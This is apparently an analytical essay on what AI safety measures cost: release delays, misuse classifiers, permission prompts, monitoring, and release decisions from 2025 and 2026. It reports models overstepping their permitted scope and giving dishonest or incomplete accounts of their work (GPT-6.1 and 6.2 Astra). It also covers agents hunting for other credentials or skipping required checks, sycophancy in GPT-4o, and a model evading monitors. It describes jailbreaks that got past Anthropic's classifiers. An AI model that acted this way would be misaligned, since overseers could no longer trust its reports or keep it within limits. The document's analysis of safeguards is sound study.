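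Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wanted the country to go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", according to the Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*, though he added that Nvidia would never ship a product that was unsafe or not ready. Huang sells the chips that AI companies need, so he has a financial interest in speed. His view also rests on an unusually low estimate of the danger, and someone who is certain that a disaster won't happen has no reason to slow down to prevent it. Dina (2026) points out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, a few weeks after saying that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control.

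Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes at length a post in which Sacks told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough. But he opposed making a slowdown depend on a government approval process or an exemption from competition law. He had earlier called approval before release a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction that models would wait in line for their tests while China won.

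Sacks also thinks that companies already have commercial reasons to be careful. A serious cyberattack by one of their products could bring enormous lawsuits, and customers don't want models that behave unpredictably. He considers it good business to give up some "raw power for reliability and predictability". His argument is plausible for failures that customers notice, but much less so for harm to outsiders that a company could never pay for.

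Sacks's two claims are somewhat in tension. If the leading American companies are as far ahead as he suggests, they can wait for a while without letting China overtake them, but if China is close behind, they have much less freedom to slow down. A company with a six-month lead could spend two months on extra tests and still be four months ahead. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive, because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at only a few months, so such a pause could not be long.

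Amodei calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", for three reasons. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he thinks AI's benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He does support a slower pace, including waiting periods before some new models. Mowshowitz thinks the worry about China is manageable because the American lead is larger than Amodei supposes. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. The question is useful because China's participation would remove only the first of Amodei's three reasons.

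Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a slowdown in the United States alone would be too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would resume research as slowly as the country could without losing. It is unclear whether China would agree to a slowdown. According to Alberto, the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposals an attempt to hold back China's AI. But Amodei notes that the White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

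The argument from rivals and the argument from forgone benefits partly weaken each other. If a competitor is about to release a similar model next month, one company's delay can prevent only about a month of harm, but it deprives the public of only about a month of benefits. If no competitor is close, the public loses more by waiting, but the company keeps its lead.

The delay does more damage if the competitor is less careful, because the public then gets a more dangerous model rather than just getting the same one slightly later. Amodei thinks a careful company that falls behind also has less power to raise the industry's standards. But he accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so the public is not obviously safer when a careful company stays in front.

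### The value of waiting for an answer

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out how to compare the cost of waiting with its possible benefits in decisions such as whether to develop wild land. An owner who leaves an ancient forest standing can still cut it down next year, but can't restore it once it is cut. They showed that when a harm is irreversible and waiting will bring information, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value. People who plan around the average outcome overlook this value, and so take irreversible steps too readily.

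Suppose that a new AI model would earn 10 in each of two periods, counting both profits and public benefits. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous. If it is, it still earns 10 in its first period of use, but it also causes a permanent loss of 200 and earns nothing afterwards. The company can release it now, or wait one period for a test that will certainly reveal any danger:

Release now: 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (10 − 200) = −1

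Wait: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

If the company had to make a final decision today, it should never release the model, since releasing is worth −1 and not releasing is worth 0. Being able to wait before deciding raises the value of the project from 0 to 9, even though the company gives up half the possible earnings by waiting.

Now suppose the company could withdraw the model after one period and repair most of the damage, so that the loss was only 20. Releasing now would be worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (10 − 20) = 17, while waiting would still be worth 9. Gradual release works well for reversible failures because the company learns about the danger from the release itself, with a loss it can tolerate.

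Waiting rarely gives a certain answer, however. Let *q* be the probability that the test reveals the danger if there is one. If the company releases the model whenever the test finds nothing, and the loss is again 200, waiting is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (1 − *q*) × (10 − 200) = 9 − 19(1 − *q*)

| Chance that waiting reveals the danger (*q*) | Value of waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | Never release |
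| 0.5 | −0.5 | Never release |
| 0.8 | 5.2 | Wait |
| 1 | 9 | Wait |

Waiting is better than releasing now only if *q* is above about 0.47, and better than never releasing only if *q* is above about 0.53. If *q* is zero, waiting is worse than releasing immediately, because the company takes the same risk for half the earnings. The value of a delay therefore depends entirely on what people learn or build during it. What they build can make waiting worthwhile even without better tests. If *q* were zero but engineers used the delay to reduce the chance of danger from 10% to 2%, waiting would be worth 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (10 − 200) = 6.

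The example also shows that someone who thinks tests can't detect a dangerous model, perhaps because it would hide its intentions, should oppose the release altogether, as Yudkowsky does. A longer round of the same tests would not help.

Amodei applies similar reasoning to the pace of AI as a whole. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he asked what they would do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so he thinks studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine" for research. He now believes that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if developers used them well for safety work. This reasoning is consistent with opposing a pause in 2023 and supporting a slower pace now on that condition.

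### Adopting a technology that may be hard to withdraw

After a company releases a technology, other businesses decide how much to rely on it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises productivity but might also cause serious harm. Industries that have adopted it may be unable to go back if the harm appears. Society learns about the risk over time, which is a reason to hold back at first and expand as confidence grows. In their model, the best path is gradual adoption that typically speeds up.

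Acemoglu and Lensman find that a faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption. This happens when the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. For instance, an AI system that can run twice as much of the electricity grid could also black out twice as much of it. If the damage didn't grow with productivity, faster improvement would mainly increase the benefits lost by waiting.

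The case for gradual adoption also depends on the harm being hard to reverse and on people learning more about the dangers as time passes. If every industry could easily switch back, it would often be better to adopt early and retreat when something went wrong, as in the example with a loss of 20. If people learned about the dangers only by using the technology, holding back would slow their learning. A small trial might then be better than either waiting or adopting the technology everywhere.

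In the model, unregulated businesses adopt the technology too quickly when they don't pay for all the damage they cause. A rule that treats every industry alike helps but usually isn't enough, because the risks differ. A faulty AI system is easier to remove from an advertising agency than from a power grid. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the two economists tentatively favoured a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on particular uses. Their work therefore supports delay most strongly where the technology would be hardest to withdraw, and gives less reason to delay every use equally.

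### When a waiting period makes the product worse

Even where delay would help, a rule that requires it can backfire. The preprint *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two companies racing to release an AI system. The longer a company works on its system, the better and safer the system becomes, though with diminishing returns, but the first company to release gets more of the market. Each company therefore wants to release slightly before the other, and both release too early. As an example of this pressure, Qi cites Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop a commitment to pause.

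Now suppose that a regulator makes each company submit its finished system and then wait for a fixed period. If the company can't change the system during that time, the race moves to the date of submission. The companies stop work earlier in order to release at the same time as before, and the public gets a worse product. In Qi's numerical example, time is in arbitrary units and quality approaches a maximum of 1:

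| Rule | Time when work stops | Time of release | Quality at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Wait of 0.19, with the system frozen | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Wait of 0.19, with work continuing | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Ideal minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 2.64 | 0.93 |

The waiting period therefore nearly halves quality if it freezes the system, but raises quality by about a third if work continues. Qi's result requires a freeze, intense competition and an advantage for whoever submits first. If any of these conditions fails, a waiting period may improve matters or make no difference. Qi also finds that a freeze does more damage when progress is unpredictable, because the company can no longer respond to bad news by working longer.

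The model also leaves out the main reason for a review, which is that it might find a fault. In the model, nobody discovers a fault during the waiting period or refuses permission to release, so it is like the earlier example with *q* equal to zero. Qi acknowledges that a review could be worth more than the quality lost if it filtered out bad systems. The assumption that better systems are always safer is also doubtful for AI. More development can make an AI system better at both its job and cyberattacks, in which case stopping work earlier might reduce the harm.

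In the model, a minimum standard does better than a waiting period because a company gains nothing by submitting an unfinished system. But this assumes the regulator can measure quality and knows where to set the standard. Qi notes that a standard nobody can define precisely may turn into a delay in practice.

Allowing work to continue during a review creates a different problem, because regulators freeze a product to test the version people will use. A developer that retrained its model after the tests might fix one fault and introduce another. Regulators could allow repairs and then repeat the most important tests on the final version. This would take longer, but it would keep much of the benefit of both making repairs and testing what is released.

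## What safety measures cost in everyday use

Filters, permission checks and monitors add a burden every time somebody uses the finished product, through refused requests, extra computing, interruptions or unfinished work, whereas a launch delay happens only once. These burdens vary enormously between measures, and some have shrunk quickly.

### Why a good filter mostly blocks harmless requests

Misuse classifiers look for requests that are very rare. The imaginary classifier described earlier caught 95% of dangerous requests and wrongly blocked one harmless request in 200. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, a tenth of the rate in that example, then out of 10 million requests the classifier catches 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly blocks about 50,000 harmless ones. Only about one in 530 blocked requests is dangerous.

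If *b* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *s* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* its false alarm rate, then the share of blocked requests that are dangerous is

*bs* / [*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

When *b* is tiny, *f* affects this share far more than *s* does. In the example, a classifier that caught every dangerous request would block only five more of them, while one with half the false alarm rate would block 25,000 fewer harmless requests. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000 for even half of the blocked requests to be dangerous.

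Blocking 50,000 harmless requests may still be worthwhile. If each false alarm wastes a dollar's worth of somebody's time, the classifier costs about $530 for each dangerous request it stops. That is worth paying if even one in a million of those dangerous requests would otherwise have led to a disaster costing $1 billion, but not if the worst outcome is some rude text.

A developer can also apply stricter rules only where dangerous requests are more common. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk. If one request in 100 from such accounts were dangerous, about two-thirds of the requests blocked by the classifier in the example would be dangerous. False alarms would then affect far fewer people, though some of them would be security researchers with good reasons for asking.

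### How Anthropic made its classifiers cheaper

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on the drawbacks of such a filter. Its Constitutional Classifiers guard its Claude models against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted topics, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to write training examples for the classifiers. One classifier checks what the user writes, and another checks the answer as the model produces it, so it can stop a dangerous answer partway through.

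In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) first describe a prototype that put protection ahead of everything else. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it too restrictive to use as a product.

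The team then gave the classifiers many more examples of harmless requests, reset their thresholds and built them from a smaller model. The refusal rate fell to about 1.74%, with the same subjects forbidden. A version that covered only chemical weapons cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5% in automated tests. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and false alarms were more noticeable on questions about chemistry. This version also raised computing costs by 23.7%, which would be an extra $237 million a year for a company that spent $1 billion a year on running its models.

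Further testing showed that attackers could get past the classifiers by scattering a forbidden question across computer code, or by telling the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" so that its answer looked innocent when read alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore built a single classifier that reads the question and answer together. It was harder to fool, but needed 50% more computing than the earlier pair.

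Two changes then reduced the computation required. One was a cascade, in which a first classifier that needs little computation screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second that needs more. The first classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because its flags lead to a second check instead of a refusal. The other change was to use a linear probe as the first classifier. A probe is a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes while writing its answer. In one example, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations for each word or piece of a word, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

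In the final system, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system refused 0.05% of all traffic. Out of 10 million requests, it would send about 550,000 to the second stage and refuse about 5,000.

| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attacks | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
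| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final system has a computing overhead of about 1% and refuses 87% fewer harmless requests than the original. The 87% figure compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% measured for the original in 2025. In the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, the earlier design refused only 0.073% of harmless requests, so the like-for-like reduction is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused fewer harmless requests than the final one.

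The evidence that protection improved is encouraging but limited. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attacks on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the earlier design. If the two systems were equally strong, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding at most one weakness in the final system. It is much clearer that the final system uses less computation, and there was no sign that this weakened protection.

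### Permission prompts that nobody reads

Permission prompts take up users' attention rather than computing power. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August 2026, they were approving 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

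Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped paying attention. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work, so they do object when a question seems worth their time. It can also be sensible to approve prompts without reading them. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read properly, a user has to read for nearly three hours, on average, to catch one dangerous prompt.

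To test people's attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects, but the decline is consistent with repetition wearing people down.

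A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the program to stop asking about commands. A safeguard that constantly interrupts people may therefore protect them less than a weaker one they leave on.

Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, uses another model for most approvals. Edits to files inside the user's project and commands that only read information go ahead without a check. For other actions, a classifier first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. If the decision is to block, the classifier evaluates the action again with more careful reasoning. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

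| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 21, but it lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

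Anthropic also reduced the harm from each false alarm. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The program prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In a task with 500 checked actions, a false alarm rate of 0.4% gives an 87% chance of at least one wrongful block, so auto mode would be unusable for long tasks if every block ended the session.

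In the August experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen. Teams that adopted it also submitted about 25% more code changes, though the most productive teams may have been the first to adopt it. Auto mode seems to have improved both safety and operational reliability compared with prompts that people barely read. Anthropic does not claim that auto mode is better than a careful human, and still recommends that people review risky changes to important systems themselves.

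Auto mode's error rates also depend heavily on how clearly users say what they want. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test, used deliberately ambiguous instructions and found far more misses, partly because auto mode does not check edits to project files. Of the test's 253 actions, auto mode let through 81% of the dangerous ones and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones.

### The cost of watching a whole task

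Some misbehaviour only becomes visible across many steps. An agent might copy a password in one step and use it on someone else's server an hour later. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it therefore added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever the model operates tools for customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that this had a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure.

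If a monitor rereads an agent's whole record after every step, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps to watch a 100-step task. Checking only after every tenth step reduces this to 550, but the agent can then take nine more steps before the monitor notices a problem. Engineers can avoid some of this work by storing earlier calculations, but they still have to choose between using less computation and catching problems sooner.

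Unlike a permission prompt, a monitor interrupts the user only when it raises an alarm, so its cost is mostly money. This makes it easy for customers to accept, but also easy for a company to cut back unnoticed. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it stopped charging subscribers for the computing that the checks used, which removed one reason to switch the checks off.

Monitoring also provides less protection if the model can hide what it is doing. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers told it to commit sabotage.

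### When Waymo's cars stopped to ask

A safety measure that causes little disruption on most days can cause a lot on an unusual one. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car would also send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to cross, and wait for the answer.

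Workers usually answered requests for confirmation quickly. According to a filing by Waymo (2026) to California's utilities regulator, the cars had no notable problems during the first hours of the power cut. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stood still at intersections, adding to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

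Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without help, though some had other causes, such as heavy traffic. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The cars could usually handle a dark intersection, but they sent more requests at once than the people confirming their decisions could answer.

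Queues like this grow quickly once requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Suppose 20 workers can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. At 35 requests a minute, there is little delay. At 50 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait seven and a half minutes. A company that planned for the average day would not expect this, because on an average day the cars do not all become uncertain for the same reason.

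Stopping when in doubt is a form of fail-safe design, but a stopped car can endanger others if it blocks their way. The San Francisco transport agency SFCTA reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

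Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the episode was an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Waymo's explanation partly supports this. The company said it had adopted the confirmation rule out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting it to a much larger fleet.

Waymo now marks areas that have lost power, which accounts for the dark signals and reduces the cars' requests for human checks. It also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests so that managers can respond sooner, and promised to stay in contact with the city during large emergencies. Uber had dealt with false alarms by delaying its test car's response to real hazards, whereas Waymo removed some of the uncertainty that caused the requests. However, fewer people now check the cars' decisions at dark intersections.

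### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

For an AI agent, the conflict can arise in the model itself, before anyone adds a filter or a monitor. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, soon after GPT-6 Astra, but announced on 28 September that it would not.

The new model was better in ways that customers would have noticed. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model*, it wrote better and handled complex jobs better on its own. It also showed less of what the industry calls laziness. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* defines this as a tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) describes it as taking shortcuts to an easy answer instead of doing a thorough job.

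But GPT-6.1 Astra was worse at staying within scope. It sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission, and Digital Trends reported that it could use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. It was also less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps it had and had not taken. A user who receives a false account of the work may never discover that the agent exceeded its scope.

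Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, presented this conflict between scope and laziness as general. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," she told *The Wall Street Journal*, according to Digital Trends.

OpenAI was still looking for the cause when it cancelled the release, but the way developers train agents suggests a likely one. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If the model scores well for finishing a task and gets nothing for abandoning it, it learns to keep going when it meets an obstacle, whether the obstacle is accidental, such as a missing file, or a limit somebody set on purpose.

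Anthropic's internal records contain several examples of agents trying to get around obstacles to finish a task. One agent met a login error and began searching for other credentials it could use. Another tried to deploy new software, failed a required check, and tried again with an option that skipped the check. A grader who looked only at whether the task was finished would have rewarded both.

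The obvious remedy is to penalise agents for crossing limits, but this works only if the graders are good enough. Suppose an agent that reaches a deliberate limit scores 0 if it stops and 1 if it crosses the limit and finishes. Graders catch a crossing with probability *c*, and the agent then loses *P* points instead of gaining one. On average, crossing the limit scores

(1 − *c*) − *cP*

so the agent learns to stop only if *P* is greater than (1 − *c*)/*c*. If graders catch one crossing in ten, the penalty has to be more than 9.

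Graders will also sometimes punish an agent for getting past an accidental obstacle in an acceptable way. If they do this with probability *f*, persistence is worthwhile only when the penalty *P* is less than (1 − *f*)/*f*. If *f* is 5%, any penalty between 9 and 19 produces an agent that respects limits and still works hard. If *f* is 10%, any penalty large enough to stop the agent from crossing limits would also teach it to give up at ordinary obstacles, which is the laziness that OpenAI was trying to remove.

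The same incentives could explain the dishonest reports. An agent that admits it crossed a limit is easier to catch, and one that admits it left work unfinished loses credit. If graders rely on the agent's own summary, training may reward misleading summaries.

Outside experts largely welcomed the cancellation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. The comparison also leaves out the model's improved capabilities, which make the decision difficult. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned against simply training the model to do better on the tests that revealed the problem, because this might leave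 the underlying cause in place.

OpenAI's customers did not wait long for an improved model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two to seven weeks after customers would have received GPT-6.1. However, the problem with honest reporting partly remained. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's assessment that the new model behaved much like GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

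### Improving both sides at once

GPT-6 Astra is evidence that a safer model need not be less useful. OpenAI said it responds more safely to harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol, and took the forbidden shortcut in none of OpenAI's scope tests. OpenAI's launch summary gives no figures for refusals of harmless requests, so it is unclear how much those fell.

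This is consistent with what Jain said about GPT-6.1, because a model with better judgement can reduce both kinds of error, as a better classifier can. GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have become more persistent without becoming equally good at recognising when to stop.

Better design can also reduce the delays caused by an agent's questions. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes advice to let the model make reasonable assumptions and keep working as long as its steps are reversible, but to have it check with the user before taking an irreversible one. Developers can also let it ask a question while it continues with any work that does not depend on the answer, so that an hour's wait for a reply delays only part of the task.

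Problems are harder to engineer away when the information needed to settle a question is missing. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that auto mode had let through, it found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Someone who writes "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) may or may not want the agent to overwrite the project's history. If the user hasn't thought about it, even a perfect classifier can't find the answer in the conversation, and somebody has to ask the user.

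If 1,000 people send exactly the same question about a toxin and one of them is a poisoner, a misuse classifier that checks only the question must either let the poisoner's through or block the other 999. A developer could do better by checking who the users are, but this would take users' time and reduce their privacy.

Some tasks also can't be finished within the limits the user has set. If 2% of an agent's tasks are impossible in this way, an agent that always stays within its limits can complete at most 98%. A rival that completes 99% must be exceeding its limits on at least half of the impossible tasks. But a customer who compares the two completion rates will think the rival is more reliable.

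## Which side won in release decisions of 2025 and 2026

Customers who choose the agent with the highest completion rate put pressure on developers at every launch, and each developer has to decide how much to give up for a safety concern. On the public record, operational demands mostly prevailed in the spring of 2025, and safety concerns mostly did from August 2026, though usually for a few weeks at a time.

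In the table, a safety concern prevailed if it led the company to give up time, money or abilities it would otherwise have kept.

| Case | Known safety concern | Opposing demand | Decision and aftermath | What prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | It might help people make biological weapons | Rivals were rushing out models | Anthropic spent almost a week on checks, then released it | Safety, at a small cost |
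| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | None that Google made public | Early use and feedback | Google released it without a model card, which followed about three weeks later | Demand, at least over disclosure |
| OpenAI's o3, April 2025 | Testers said they had too little time | Competition | Some testers had less than a week before the planned launch | Demand, according to testers; OpenAI disagreed |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Expert testers felt that something was off | Users in trials liked it | OpenAI launched it and withdrew it within days | Demand, then safety |
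| Astra's development, August 2026 | Possible "Critical" cyber abilities, and the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI wanted a general release soon | OpenAI paused some training and delayed the release | Safety |
| GPT-6 Astra's release, September 2026 | "Critical" cyber abilities and reasoning that was harder to monitor | Rivals launched models the same week | OpenAI released it but restricted its strongest cyber abilities | Each in part |
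| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | Agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites | Progress on the next models | OpenAI paused training of its latest models | Safety |
| Anthropic's releases, November 2026 | Misuse classifiers fell short of its standard | Revenue, soon after a stock market debut | Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models and limited internal use of one | Safety |
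| Anthropic's training, November 2026 | Theft of the model, and alignment | A lead of at most a few months | Anthropic put off training by at least six weeks | Safety |

### Less time for testing

In April 2025, Cristina Criddle of the *Financial Times* reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI had cut its safety tests from months to days. Her eight sources, all familiar with the testing, blamed competition. Testers had six months to test GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, but some testers of o3, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

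OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

Both accounts could be accurate. A computer can put 1,000 prepared questions about pathogens to a model in an afternoon, and another month would add nothing. But automation helps most with dangers that somebody has already thought of. The discoveries the GPT-4 tester described took people weeks of trial and error, and a shorter schedule is most likely to miss discoveries of that kind. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, also wrote that it had examined o3 in a relatively short time and expected more effort would have drawn out better performance.

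Criddle's sources also complained that some tests used earlier versions of a model instead of the one the public received. OpenAI said the versions were basically identical. Any retraining between the test and the launch makes the test results less reliable, and it is hard to know how much less without repeating the test.

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April. No disaster followed, but that is little evidence that the tests were adequate, just as a year without an accident is little evidence that a removed safeguard was unnecessary. The *Financial Times* report is good evidence that the launch date had begun to limit the testing, but weaker evidence that the testing was inadequate, because OpenAI's critics did not identify a danger in o3 that a longer test would have caught.

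### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model and its test results. Google called the release experimental, and within days it offered the model to free users of its chatbot. Tulsee Doshi, who directed the Gemini products, told TechCrunch that experimental releases were meant to gather feedback. She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish a card once it was generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April, and several outside experts criticised it for leaving out important details.

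The dispute continued into August 2025, when *TIME* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking a promise to be open about its safety tests, which it and other companies had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

This Google case is the weakest evidence in the table that operational demands beat safety. Nobody has shown that Google ignored a known danger or skipped the tests, but outsiders lost three weeks in which they could have checked its work. The case also shows how a company can misuse the idea of gradual release. Google released to a very large group first and used the word "experimental" to explain why one of the checks would come later.

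Anthropic had faced a similar choice a month earlier. In mid-February 2025, according to Bloomberg Businessweek, senior members of its safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people create biological weapons without the right safeguards. The release was only days away, and competitors were hurrying out their own models. Anthropic spent almost a week on further checks and released the model slightly late. In July, OpenAI also delayed an open-weight model for more safety tests, so even in 2025 companies sometimes put safety checks ahead of the release schedule.

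### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how an operational concern outweighed a safety concern in the release of a GPT-4o update. GPT-4o was then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The company explains that the update of 25 April made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

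The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so this change weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery.

Before the launch, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard automated tests. The small share of users who tried it also seemed to like it, judging by a comparison with other users' reactions. But some expert testers, who talked to the model at length, said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test that measured sycophancy, so it had to weigh these testers' impressions against the good results. It chose to launch, and wrote afterwards that "this was the wrong call".

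By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

The trial was set up properly as a canary release, but it measured the wrong thing. If 55% of users prefer the more flattering version and one in 10,000 makes a terrible decision because of it, a comparison of preferences will still favour that version, and adding more users would only make OpenAI more confident in the wrong choice.

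The decision also resembles the conference call before the *Challenger* launch, in which engineers were worried but lacked the data to prove their case. OpenAI responded by shifting the burden of proof. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and comment on them.

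OpenAI's account deserves more trust than most company statements because it is an admission of error. It also shows why "which side won" can have two answers for one release, since demand won at launch and safety won when OpenAI withdrew the release three days later. By then the flattery was annoying users, so the two sides no longer disagreed.

### Why OpenAI slowed Astra

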